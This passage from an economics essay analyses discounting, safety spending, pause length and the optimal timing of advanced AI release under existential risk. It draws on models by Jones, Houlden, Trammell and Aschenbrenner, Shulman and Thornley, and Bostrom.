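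The bottom row shows that a person-affecting view produces the reversal without any assumption about births. Those alive today gain decades of life if the release succeeds, and the less they discount those decades, the more risk they will accept to gain them. At a ρ of 0.55%, someone who expects the Earth to hold only a limited number of people could therefore accept a 3% risk on the impersonal view and a 36% risk on the person-affecting one.

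### Discounting when the release changes growth

Under the Ramsey rule with η equal to 2, ordinary growth of 2% adds 4 percentage points to the consumption discount rate r, and growth of 10% adds 20. If ρ is 1%, the faster growth raises r from 5% to 21% and lowers the present value of $100 due in ten years from $61 to $12. After ten years of 10% growth, people would be consuming 2.7 times as much, so another dollar would do little for them.

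Their lives would not matter less. With η = 2, the money value of a year of life would rise over those ten years from 6 to 49 times today's yearly consumption, or from about $240,000 to nearly $2 million. Discounting the 49 by the growth term alone, at 20% a year, gives 6.6, which is the welfare of a person living in the tenth year.

If a release changes the growth rate g, there is also no single correct discount rate r. The $100 is worth $61 if growth stays slow and $12 if it takes off, and the decision partly determines which happens. Jones avoids the problem by adding up welfare along each path and comparing the totals.

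Interest rates offer some evidence about which path investors expect, but are hard to interpret. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use spending data instead. Five large American technology firms invested $381 billion in 2025 and forecast about $755 billion for 2026. Productivity in the AI sector would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for the investment projected up to 2027 to break even.

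Wachter and Wachter then allow for two more jumps of the same size by 2030, each with a 50% chance. AI adds about 5% to GDP by 2030 if neither happens, 20% if one does and 58% if both do. They use stock market valuations to infer a 4% yearly chance of further jumps after 2030 and expected long-run growth of about 7% a year.

Wachter and Wachter calculate that growth of 7%, in an economy that AI already dominates, would raise the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point. The equity premium, the extra return that investors require for holding shares, would rise by about three points. The expected return on the whole economy would rise by about 3.7 points, much as the Ramsey rule with η = 1 would suggest, but almost all of the increase would be compensation for risk.

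Demand for safe savings holds the risk-free rate down because the extra growth comes in rare jumps. In most years there is no jump, and people are poorer than the average forecast implied, so they want some safe savings for those years. Wachter and Wachter use a risk aversion of 3 but keep people's willingness to shift consumption over time at the value that corresponds to η = 1, whereas Jones uses a single η for both.

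A safety programme that has benefits whether or not AI transforms the economy should therefore be discounted at close to the risk-free rate, about 4% in these calculations, rather than at 21%. The estimate assumes that the technology firms are not, on the whole, wasting their money. Wachter and Wachter discuss the possibility of a bubble and of firms overinvesting because each hopes to win the market. Their model also includes economic disasters that cut consumption by about 14%, but not extinction, so it does not provide an estimate of P.

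### Pausing first

Developers seldom have to choose between releasing AI now and never releasing it. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and that his calculations apply from then on. His cutoffs are therefore a poor guide to whether a developer should wait.

When the singularity halves mortality and η = 2, the highest acceptable risk is 30%. If the actual risk is also 30%, releasing the AI is barely better than never releasing it, so waiting loses almost nothing. With Jones's numbers, a one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by just 0.11 percentage points. If the actual risk is 5%, waiting loses more, and the delay must lower the risk by 0.6 points to be worthwhile. A planner can therefore consistently accept a 30% risk over never releasing the AI and still insist on waiting if that would reduce the risk slightly.

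Houlden adds pauses to the model in which society chooses how long to run the AI. Growth is 30% with the AI and 2% without it, and the hazard starts at 1% a year. A six-month pause lowers the hazard by a twentieth or a tenth. In the best case the pause raises total welfare by 3.27%, and losses in other cases are around 0.4%. Houlden finds that the pause helps only when η is low and either the discount rate is low or the hazard falls by a tenth.

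When η is high, extra growth is worth little, so postponing it should do little harm. A direct calculation with the same growth rates, and with η = 2 and ρ = 2%, gives a gain of about 0.2% from a six-month pause that lowers the hazard by a tenth. Society would run the AI for only about two and a half years in this case, but the lower hazard during those years is worth more than the half-year of growth that the pause postpones.

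Houlden also lets society choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10% or 20% each year. The original results included pauses of 5 and 13 years, which lowered the hazard from 1% to 0.6% and 0.27% respectively. A lower discount rate made the best pause much longer, but in most other cases the best pause was zero.

In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had found local optima, which are better than slightly different choices but may be worse than very different ones. New code shows that pausing is worthwhile in some further cases. Houlden left the old table in place, so its zeros are not reliable evidence against a pause.

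### Spending money instead of time

Safety work can sometimes proceed without delaying AI. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. American agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

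In the baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of what can be eliminated. Even with these modest returns and no value on future generations, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%.

Jones then runs 10 million simulations with different values for the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1%. It is at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. It is zero when the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. In the baseline case, either lowering the risk from 1% to 0.1% or making spending a fifth as effective is enough to bring the best share to zero.

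Those two unknowns matter far more than the discount rate. Jones uses a discount rate of 1% a year for the decade before the danger arrives, and in the baseline it would have to be about 15% before spending nothing became the best choice. Time preference has little further effect because the $10 million comes from people's own choices about risk, which already reflect how much they care about their later years. Adding one future generation the size of the present population, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American today, raises the best share to spend from 15.8% to 29.5%.

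For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. He does not claim 4% was the right amount, but the response shows that societies will bear costs on this scale when the danger is visible, which is not yet true of extinction from AI.

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, using the US government's methods. They consider a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion. They judge that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

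Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's population. If Americans faced the same odds as everyone else, the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7%, the higher rate in Circular A-4, reduces the benefit to $646 billion. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so their share is worth $517 billion.

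Shulman and Thornley consider a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate more realistic. With these figures, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. The weakest input is the size of the risk reduction, which they defend by asking whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand worlds like ours. At the 7% discount rate, the package would still break even if it reduced the risk by only 0.06 percentage points.

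They deliberately avoid appealing to future generations. If the loss of all future people were overwhelmingly bad, governments would have to impose extreme costs on their citizens for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on reducing risk than governments do now, without requiring such extreme costs.

Shulman and Thornley's total covers three dangers, so it does not show that the AI measures pass the test on their own. But they allow only up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. On their most cautious assumptions, that would be worth spending if it had a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

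## Models in which waiting is also dangerous

In Jones's choice between releasing AI and never releasing it, a society that turns AI down faces no risk of extinction. But in the real world, nuclear weapons and laboratories that can alter pathogens are already dangerous, even without new AI models. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying superintelligence postpones its transition risk (also called step risk), but gives state risk more time to build up and leaves humanity exposed to other risky new technologies in the meantime.

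### When to stop waiting

Suppose that all that matters is whether humanity survives in the long run, and that a successful release would end the background danger for good. A release after t years then turns out well with probability

e^(−h₀t) × (1 − P)

The first factor is the chance of surviving the wait, which shrinks at the rate h₀. The second is the chance that the release succeeds, which grows while safety work continues. Waiting should stop when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success equals the background hazard. If P falls at a constant proportional rate k, that gain is kP/(1 − P), so the time to release is when

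P = h₀ / (h₀ + k)

This is the earlier threshold for release with no pure time preference and an unlimited prize.

A system with a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe today, a k of 10% and an h₀ of 0.1% would take 16 years to reach the threshold, which is just under 1%. Waiting that long raises the chance of a good outcome from 95% to 97.4%, and most of the remaining risk comes from the wait.

If h₀ were 1%, the threshold would be 9.1% and the system should be released at once. A government that fears a nuclear attack might use an h₀ like that for its own survival, and so accept nine times the risk that is best for humanity. Suppose P is 12% and another country shares a safety technique that cuts it to 8%, so the government releases the system immediately. That is still an improvement if the government would otherwise have released it about three years later, at 9.1%. Sharing the technique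 backfires only if something else, such as a treaty, would have stopped the release during those three years.

With h₀ back at 0.1%, adding a ρ of 1% raises the threshold from 1% to 9.9%, so a 5% risk no longer justifies any wait.

If nobody can make the system safer, time preference has the opposite effect and weakens the case for release. Without time preference, a release with a 90% chance of killing everyone is better than never releasing, because a constant hazard eventually makes extinction certain. With ρ at 1% and h₀ at 0.1%, never releasing is worth 91 years of present welfare, and release is better only if success would make life more than nine times as good.

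### Getting through faster

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner examine how the speed of technological progress as a whole affects existential risk. They conclude that the growth rate that minimises this risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. The equations and simulation used here come from an earlier version of the paper (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024).

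The first model leaves out policy. The hazard rate, h, covers every human-made danger, including AI, and depends only on the level of technology, A. Cumulative risk, X, is the hazard rate summed over all future time, and the chance that humanity never suffers a catastrophe is e^(−X). Doubling the speed of progress halves the time spent at each level of technology, and so halves the risk incurred there.

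For example, suppose humanity spends 50 years at a level where the hazard is 0.1% a year and 50 years at a level where it is 0.2%, then reaches a level that is safe. X is 0.15, which gives an 86% chance of survival. If humanity passes through both levels twice as fast, X is 0.075 and the chance of survival is 93%.

After a century, humanity has a 90% chance of having survived if technology is frozen at the first level, against 86% with progress. But the danger under the freeze never ends, and by 150 years the freeze is the riskier choice. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might be much lower than today's, but people would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if the century were repeated enough times, one standoff would presumably go wrong.

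Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) note in conference slides that concern for the short term can justify slowing technology down. If welfare in the example is the same at every level of technology, anyone with a ρ above about 1.3% should prefer the freeze. Impatience usually favours getting a technology sooner, but here the benefit of progress is safety a century from now.

*Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises the worry that speeding through a coming peak in risk is a mistake if today's risk is low and the peak is high enough. But if humanity has to cross the peak anyway, a higher peak makes it more important to cross quickly. The worry is justified if people can lower the peak while they wait, or if today's risk is so low that they could stay at this level almost indefinitely.

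All this assumes that the hazard eventually falls towards zero fast enough for X to be finite. Otherwise catastrophe is certain, and a temporary burst of progress does not prevent it. The first model gives no reason to expect the hazard to fall.

### Richer societies buy more safety

The second model supplies a reason. Society can consume everything its technology allows or give some of it up for safety, through bans on dangerous processes, for instance, or spending on pandemic detection. If x is the share it consumes, consumption is C = Ax, and the hazard is

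h = constant × A^α × x^β

Both exponents are positive, so better technology is more dangerous if x stays the same. β is greater than α, so a society that holds its consumption steady and puts all further growth into safety gets safer. β is also greater than 1, so the first sacrifices for safety reduce risk the most.

Giving up 1% of consumption costs welfare in proportion to C × C^(−η), or C^(1−η). It also lowers the hazard by about β%, which is worth β × h × W, where W is the value of humanity's future. A society that chooses well gives up consumption until the two are equal, so that

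h = C^(1−η) / (βW)

While people are poor, giving up even a little consumption for safety would leave them worse off, so they spend nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, the equation holds. If η is above 1, utility has an upper limit, so W levels off while C^(1−η) keeps shrinking, and the hazard must shrink with it. At an η of 1.5, quadrupling consumption halves the hazard once W has levelled off. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality.

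The simulation starts in 1949, with η at 1.5, ρ at 2% and technology growing by 2% a year. Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the hazard at about 0.1% today, to match Stern's figure. The hazard rises for about another 25 years and then falls, and the chance of surviving from today onwards is 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, a one-year standstill in all technology would lower it by about 0.07 points.

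A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Aschenbrenner's 2019 post about an early draft, asked why the graphs span hundreds of years when discussions of AI risk usually cover 20 to 100. The long span matters a great deal in the 2024 simulation because the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve, and roughly nine tenths of the cumulative risk comes after the peak.

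### What ρ changes

Time preference affects the hazard through W, because people who discount the future heavily see less in it to protect. Solving the model again with other values of ρ gives roughly the following:

| ρ | When spending on safety starts | Chance of survival from today |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | Already under way, at about 60% of potential consumption | 96% |
| 1% | In about 3 years | 78% |
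| 2% (the simulation) | In about 25 years | 65% |
| 4% | In about 47 years | 50% |

The top row combines Stern's ρ with a demand that few societies would accept, much like the saving rates that Dasgupta called absurd.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that a proportional rise in technology affects policy and survival much as a proportional fall in ρ does. In the simulation, though, halving ρ raises the chance of survival from 65% to 78%, while doubling the level of technology overnight raises it only to about 69%. Better technology makes people more willing to pay for safety, but unlike greater patience (a lower ρ), it also adds danger.

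Some of the model's results hold whatever ρ is. Long-run survival is possible only if η is above 1. At exactly 1 the hazard falls too slowly to prevent eventual catastrophe, and below 1 it settles at a positive level. The rate at which the hazard eventually falls does not depend on ρ either. And as long as society chooses the safety spending that is best given its own preferences, faster growth lowers cumulative risk even if society is very impatient.

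Growth also has to be fast enough. With the simulation's exponents, catastrophe is certain if technology grows no faster than the fifth power of time. Steady exponential growth is fast enough, whatever its rate.

According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, he objected that an earlier version of the model tied risk to consumption, whereas technology drives the most worrying dangers. The 2024 model ties the hazard directly to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this answers him, but it does so only if β is greater than α. Nothing guarantees that spending on safety can always offset the danger from a society's inventions, and if it can't, only giving up nearly all consumption would save that society. *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 2* calls the earlier version's hazard equation a vast simplification with little empirical evidence behind it, although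 humanity's survival in the model depends on the equation's parameters. There is similarly little evidence for the values of α and β, and survival in the 2024 model depends on them.

### When speed itself is dangerous

In the third model, unlike the earlier ones, danger comes from developing a technology rather than having it, as when a laboratory runs a risky experiment or a company switches on an AI whose effects nobody can predict. Let s be the speed of progress relative to today's, and suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to s^ζ. A given amount of technological progress takes time proportional to 1/s, so the total risk from making that progress is proportional to s^(ζ−1).

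If ζ is 1, speed doesn't change the total risk, because each experiment carries the same risk whenever it happens. Jones's models use ζ = 1. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2.8 and halves the time, so the total risk rises by 41%. If ζ is 0.5, the total risk falls by 29%. When all the danger comes from development, stopping completely is the safest course, because nobody runs the later experiments.

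Policy changes the cutoff. Once a society starts spending on safety, a small increase in speed lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(η − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values of β and η. A higher hazard prompts people to spend more, and the model assumes that the same spending protects against every experiment under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say this assumption is reasonable for monitoring wastewater for new diseases, but not for safety equipment that each laboratory has to buy for itself. A company testing AI models is probably somewhere in between, because alignment research can help with many models but each new model needs its own tests.

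The 2025 version also considers state risk and transition risk together. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, quotes its central claim. If the hazard is strictly convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that each increase in speed adds more danger than the last, then faster growth raises transition risk, and the growth rate that minimises total risk can be finite. That rate is still positive if there is any state risk.

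A small calculation shows why. Let the state hazard be a and the transition hazard bs², so that ζ is 2. The total risk of covering what is now a year's worth of progress is then

a/s + bs

The first term grows without limit as s approaches zero, so stopping cannot be best, and the second grows without limit as s increases. The safest speed is √(a/b). If a is 0.1% and b is 0.4%, making that progress at today's speed carries a risk of 0.5%. A moderate slowdown to half speed lowers the risk to 0.4%, but a severe slowdown to a quarter of today's speed brings it back to 0.5%.

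If ζ is 1 or less, faster is always safer while any state risk remains. Time preference does not affect these comparisons, since they concern only total risk. It matters to people who also care when consumption arrives.

2PM goes too far in concluding that slower progress is safer only in very narrow conditions. When ζ is 2, slowing down is safer whenever b is greater than a. Ord's figures meet that condition if we treat all his AI risk as transition risk and the rest as state risk, and the safest speed would then be about 14% below today's. But nobody has measured ζ for AI, and a different value would change the answer.

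### Applying the result to one model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main result concerns an acceleration of all technology in the same proportion, and they say explicitly that it is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies. In their second model, refusing to adopt a dangerous process means choosing a lower x, which is how a richer society makes itself safe. A developer that holds back a finished AI model for testing is closer to lowering x than to slowing the growth of A.

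The distinction is less clear if AI drives most other progress. In the comments on *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, one side argues that stopping AI would amount to halting technology, because it would end the source of nearly all growth. A commenter replies that even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving at 2027 levels, growth would still accelerate to above 5% a year as people adapted AI to robotics and other uses. Either way, holding back one model for a few months while others remain in use is a far smaller change than stopping AI.

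How such a pause affects state risk depends on what the model would have done. If it would have been a slightly better coding assistant, the hazard from nuclear weapons and pathogens is the same with or without it. State risk still builds up during the pause, but only the part that the release would have prevented counts against waiting.

Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year and releasing the AI model would cut it by a twentieth. A year's delay then adds about 0.005 percentage points of background risk and, judged by long-run survival alone, is worthwhile if it lowers P by more than that. The timing rule derived above assumes that the release would remove the whole hazard, which makes the added risk twenty times larger. That assumption suits a superintelligence that could end the time of perils, but not an ordinary new version of a chatbot.

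A pause raises state risk if the model would have strengthened defences, perhaps by speeding up vaccines, or if users turn to something worse without it. *Safe Stasis Fallacy* gives the example of the movement against nuclear power, which did not support coal but increased its use because demand for electricity kept growing. If one careful company holds back its model, customers may go to a company that tests less.

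A pause lowers state risk if the paused model would itself be a standing danger. A model that helps people make pathogens adds to the hazard as long as people can use it, and if its weights are public, nobody can withdraw it. The order in which technologies arrive therefore matters as well as their speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves suggest that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down everything. Trammell's current research topics include the effect of speed and ordering on catastrophic risk (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *Philip Trammell*).

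### When safety work lags

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves work out the most serious objection to speeding up. It applies if safety improves on a fixed schedule while capability can be accelerated. In their example, technology grows as (1 + t)^k̂, where k̂ measures its speed, and safety measures multiply the hazard by (1 + t)^(−2). If k̂ is below 1, safety outpaces capability and cumulative risk is finite, but if k̂ is 1 or more, catastrophe is certain.

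If the hazard is scaled down to start at 10% a year, the chance of long-run survival is 82% when k̂ is 0.5 and 67% when it is 0.75, then drops abruptly to zero when k̂ reaches 1 and stays there for higher values. Acceleration was safe in the first model because it brought protection forward along with the danger, whereas in this model it brings forward only the danger.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner answer that safety measures need not follow a fixed timetable. A society that expects faster progress has more to lose, so it should spend more on safety straight away. They concede that this depends on good policy, and that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn the result. Shulman and Thornley find that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes, which is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Competition makes the problem worse, because a developer that releases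 early keeps most of the revenue while everyone shares the risk. More spending may not eliminate the lag in safety either, if some safety research takes time regardless of funding.

The same objection can count against a pause if safety research depends on capability research. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, distinguishes safety progress from capability restraint, which means holding back the development of more powerful systems. The two may conflict when researchers need more capable models to study the models' dangers or to help with safety research. If a pause cut k from 10% to 2% in the first example of this section, the threshold for release would rise from 1% to 4.8%, and the best wait would fall from 16 years to about two and a half.

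## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch superintelligence

In the models of Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the harm of waiting is the risk that humanity goes extinct in the meantime, perhaps 0.1% a year. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which Bostrom circulated in February 2026, counts a much larger harm. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured ageing could save most people still alive when it arrived.

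Bostrom's 2026 paper takes a person-affecting view and finds that the best delay before launch is usually a few years or less, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. His earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* justified delays of millions of years.

### Launching now or never

The simplest version of the model allows only two options, launching immediately or never. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. (Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide, and the median age is a little over 30.) After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate, people live another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch kills everyone at once.

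Launching therefore raises life expectancy if

(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any catastrophe probability P below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the bar would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

Some readers thought Bostrom considered a 97% risk acceptable. He replied that the figure shows only that launching at any lower risk would raise life expectancy under the model's assumptions. It does not account for how the extra years are distributed, and it values a person's thousandth extra year as much as the tenth. Bostrom also states in the paper that he is not endorsing any particular policy.

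The 97% also depends on having no pure time preference (ρ). With an individual mortality hazard of 2.5% before launch (m₀) and 1/1,400 afterwards (m₁), the bar is

1 − (ρ + m₁)/(ρ + m₀)

It drops to 61% at a ρ of 1.5% and to 44% at 3%. Most of a 1,400-year life is centuries away, so at 3% the whole life is worth only 33 years of present welfare, compared with 18 for an ordinary remaining life.

Waiting can be better than launching now even when the risk is below the bar. If the risk is 50%, launching immediately gives people 700 more years on average, far more than 40. But if safety work cuts the risk by 20% a year, waiting about seven years before launching gives them 1,059.

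### The timing rule

To find the best launch date, Bostrom adds up the years people can expect before the launch and the years they can expect after it. With ρ at zero, a launch after t years gives

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P)/m₁

The first term is the ordinary life people have before the launch. The second is the chance of living until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. P falls from its initial level at the rate k. A positive ρ is added to both mortality hazards.

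The best date is the one at which waiting slightly longer brings no further gain. This is the condition behind the hurdle for delay, with individual mortality in place of extinction. When life after launch is longer but no better, it becomes

(ρ + m₁) + kP = (ρ + m₀)(1 − P)

The ρ on the left cancels part of the ρ on the right, leaving

P = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + k)

The time to launch is when P has fallen to this level. If it is already lower, the best delay is zero.

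Suppose the initial risk is 50% and falls by 20% a year (a continuous rate k of about 22%). Without time preference, the threshold is 9.8% and P reaches it after 7.3 years. At a ρ of 3%, the threshold is 8.7% and the best delay is 7.8 years. Time preference greatly reduces the value of a long life, so the bar for launching now rather than never more than halves between these two cases. But it has little effect on how long to keep reducing the risk before launch, and the best launch date is only six months later.

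Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk halves every year, the best delay in the example is 3.9 years without time preference, because most of the risk is soon removed. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the best delay is zero, because the deaths during a delay outweigh the gain in safety. If it falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years.

A forum commenter worried that the model would postpone the launch forever. If it recommends a three-year wait today, and the people alive next year also have 40 years left on average, it seems they should wait another three years. But P will be lower by then, so the remaining wait will be shorter. The threshold stays the same whenever anyone does the calculation, whereas present bias would change it.

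### Better lives as well as longer ones

So far a year of life has been equally good before and after the launch. With a welfare ratio of q, the threshold has the same form as the earlier one for extinction:

[(ρ + m₀) − (ρ + m₁)/q] / (ρ + m₀ + k)

This is a rearrangement of the formula in Appendix C of the paper. It also shows exactly when time preference changes from a reason to wait into a reason to hurry. Raising ρ raises the threshold, and so brings the launch forward, if

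q > 1 + (m₀ − m₁)/k

In the example, the right-hand side is 1.11, so life after launch needs to be only 11% better for a higher ρ to favour an earlier launch. If q is 2, raising ρ from zero to 3% brings the best launch date forward from 7.2 years to 5.6.

The switching point is higher when safety work is slow. It is 1.23 if the risk falls by 10% a year and 3.4 if it falls by 1%. Bostrom's published results follow this pattern, as the following delays show:

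| ρ | 50% risk falling 10% a year, q = 1 | 50% risk falling 10% a year, q = 2 | 80% risk falling 1% a year, q = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years | 21.9 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 27.1 years |
| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years | 31.4 years |

In the last column, impatient people prefer to wait even though life after a successful launch is twice as good. Safety improves so slowly in this case that the best time to launch comes while the risk is still around 60%. Expected welfare just after the launch is therefore lower than welfare before it, and an impatient person dislikes that drop. Bostrom is right that discounting speeds up the launch when the quality gap is "sufficiently large", but how large the gap must be depends on how fast safety improves.

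### Whose deaths count

Bostrom says he may never do his planned analysis of the impersonal view, but a simple version requires changing only the hazard. In this version, a background extinction hazard of 0.1% a year replaces m₀, and a successful launch is assumed to remove that hazard completely. The table gives the best delay when the initial risk is 50% and falls by 20% a year.

| Hazard that counts | q | Delay at ρ = 0 | Delay at ρ = 3% |
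| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual death, 2.5% falling to 0.07% | 1 | 7.3 years | 7.8 years |
| Individual death, 2.5% falling to 0.07% | 2 | 7.2 years | 5.6 years |
| Extinction, 0.1% falling to zero | 1 | 21.1 years | 21.7 years |
| Extinction, 0.1% falling to zero | 2 | 21.1 years | 9.3 years |

When quality of life stays the same, changing whose deaths count moves the launch by about 14 years, while changing ρ moves it by about half a year. Without time preference, the risk at launch is 9.8% if individual deaths count and 0.45% if only extinction does.

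The bottom row is an exception. For someone who worries only about extinction, a ρ of 3% is thirty times the hazard, so once life after launch is better, impatience becomes the main reason to hurry. Time preference matters less on the person-affecting view because ordinary mortality already gives people a strong reason not to wait.

A constant 2.5% mortality hazard gives the right average lifespan but is too high for the near future, because most people die in old age. The 170,000 daily deaths in Bostrom's introduction come to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. The timing rule still works when mortality changes over time, as long as m₀ is the death rate around the launch date. With a death rate of 0.8 or 0.9%, the threshold is between 3 and 4%, and the best delay in the first row of the table rises from 7.3 years to about 12. The 97% bar stays the same because it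 depends only on average life expectancy.

Age matters for the same reason. For someone with a constant risk of death and an average of ten years left, the best delay is 2.2 years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the mortality rate that the model assumes after a successful launch. Unless life also becomes better, they gain almost nothing from a launch before their own risk of death starts to rise.

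Bostrom acknowledges these conflicts and argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the launch forward, because people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The launch would move later if people who reach about 70 have had a full life and gain little from further years, because young people would then have the most at stake in a failed launch. Bostrom thinks this idea appeals because old age now often brings poor health and loneliness. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

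### Pausing once the system exists

The simple timing rule assumes that safety improves at a steady rate. Bostrom expects progress to be fastest just after developers build a system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it to help with their work. He expects progress to slow later as they run out of easy problems.

In the scenario where such a system already exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. Life after launch is twice as good as life before it, and ρ is 3%. Bostrom finds that the best pause is zero if the initial risk is 1%, 3.6 months if it is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

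These lengths recur because each one ends just as safety progress slows. In the 50% case, the risk has dropped to about 26% after 1.3 years. Another year of waiting would then remove only about 1.3 percentage points, which is too little to offset the deaths and the postponed benefits. The results therefore depend heavily on the assumed timetable for safety research, and the paper offers no measurements to support it.

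If developers can also speed up the work before the pause, the best plan often has them do so. Bostrom summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose the system is five years away, the initial risk is 50%, and safety work lowers the risk by 5% a year until the system exists. The best plan is to build the system immediately, if that is possible, and then pause for 1.3 years. This raises the risk at launch to 26%, from about 20% if developers take the full five years and then pause for the same time. A person-affecting planner who expects 2.5% of people to die each year may accept the added risk to launch five years sooner. Someone concerned only with human survival would accept six extra percentage points of risk to avoid five years of a 0.1% annual hazard, which adds up to half a percentage point.

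In practice, nobody knows the initial risk. Bostrom therefore considers a developer who starts with seven possible values for it, between 1% and 99%, and thinks them equally likely. To learn more, the developer tests the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten, so a single pass is weak evidence of safety, but repeated failures are strong evidence of danger.

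In the scenario above, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the risk falls by 10% a year instead of 5% during the five-year stage, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the average risk at launch. The developer does better with tests in both cases, because it can launch safer systems early and hold back dangerous ones. Testing helps only if the developer is willing to act on a bad result.

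Bostrom also lists ways a real pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful developers or secret military projects, a temporary ban might become permanent, or hardware might keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden leap in capability when it ends. He is more favourable to a leading developer using some of its lead to make its system safer, since this needs no new regulator and ends when a rival catches up. He puts current leads at a few months, which could be enough for the 3.6-month pause, but the 1.3-year pause would probably need an agreement with rivals.

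### Lower mortality and caution about risk

People have less reason to hurry the launch if their risk of dying is already lower. Bostrom tests this by letting mortality fall to the post-launch level as soon as the system exists, before anyone launches it. The table gives the best pause in the same scenario, and the results if mortality doubles instead.

| Initial risk | Ordinary mortality, ρ = 3% | Very low mortality, ρ = 3% | Very low mortality, ρ = 1.5% | Doubled mortality, ρ = 3% |
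| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years | 2.6 years |

With mortality already low, the main drawback of waiting is that people live ordinary lives for longer before they get something better. Patient people mind this less, so halving the discount rate ρ more than doubles the optimal length of the pause when the initial risk is 50%.

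A medical breakthrough can justify a longer pause even if it arrives after the pause begins. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry about the same risk of death for them as waiting less than ten years does now.

The calculations for a pause after the system exists also allow for people's caution about gambling with their lives. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, even though it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom therefore raises discounted, quality-adjusted life-years to the power of 0.74, in line with studies of how people value longer lives. Doubling someone's years then makes their future only 1.67 times as valuable, which is too little to justify a 50% chance of immediate death.

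This kind of caution lengthens the best delay but doesn't change the overall conclusions. When the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, with ρ at 3% and q at 2, the best delay in Bostrom's steady-progress model rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. In the choice between launching now and never launching, the same power lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%, because 1,400 years is so much longer than 40.

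### Objections about future people

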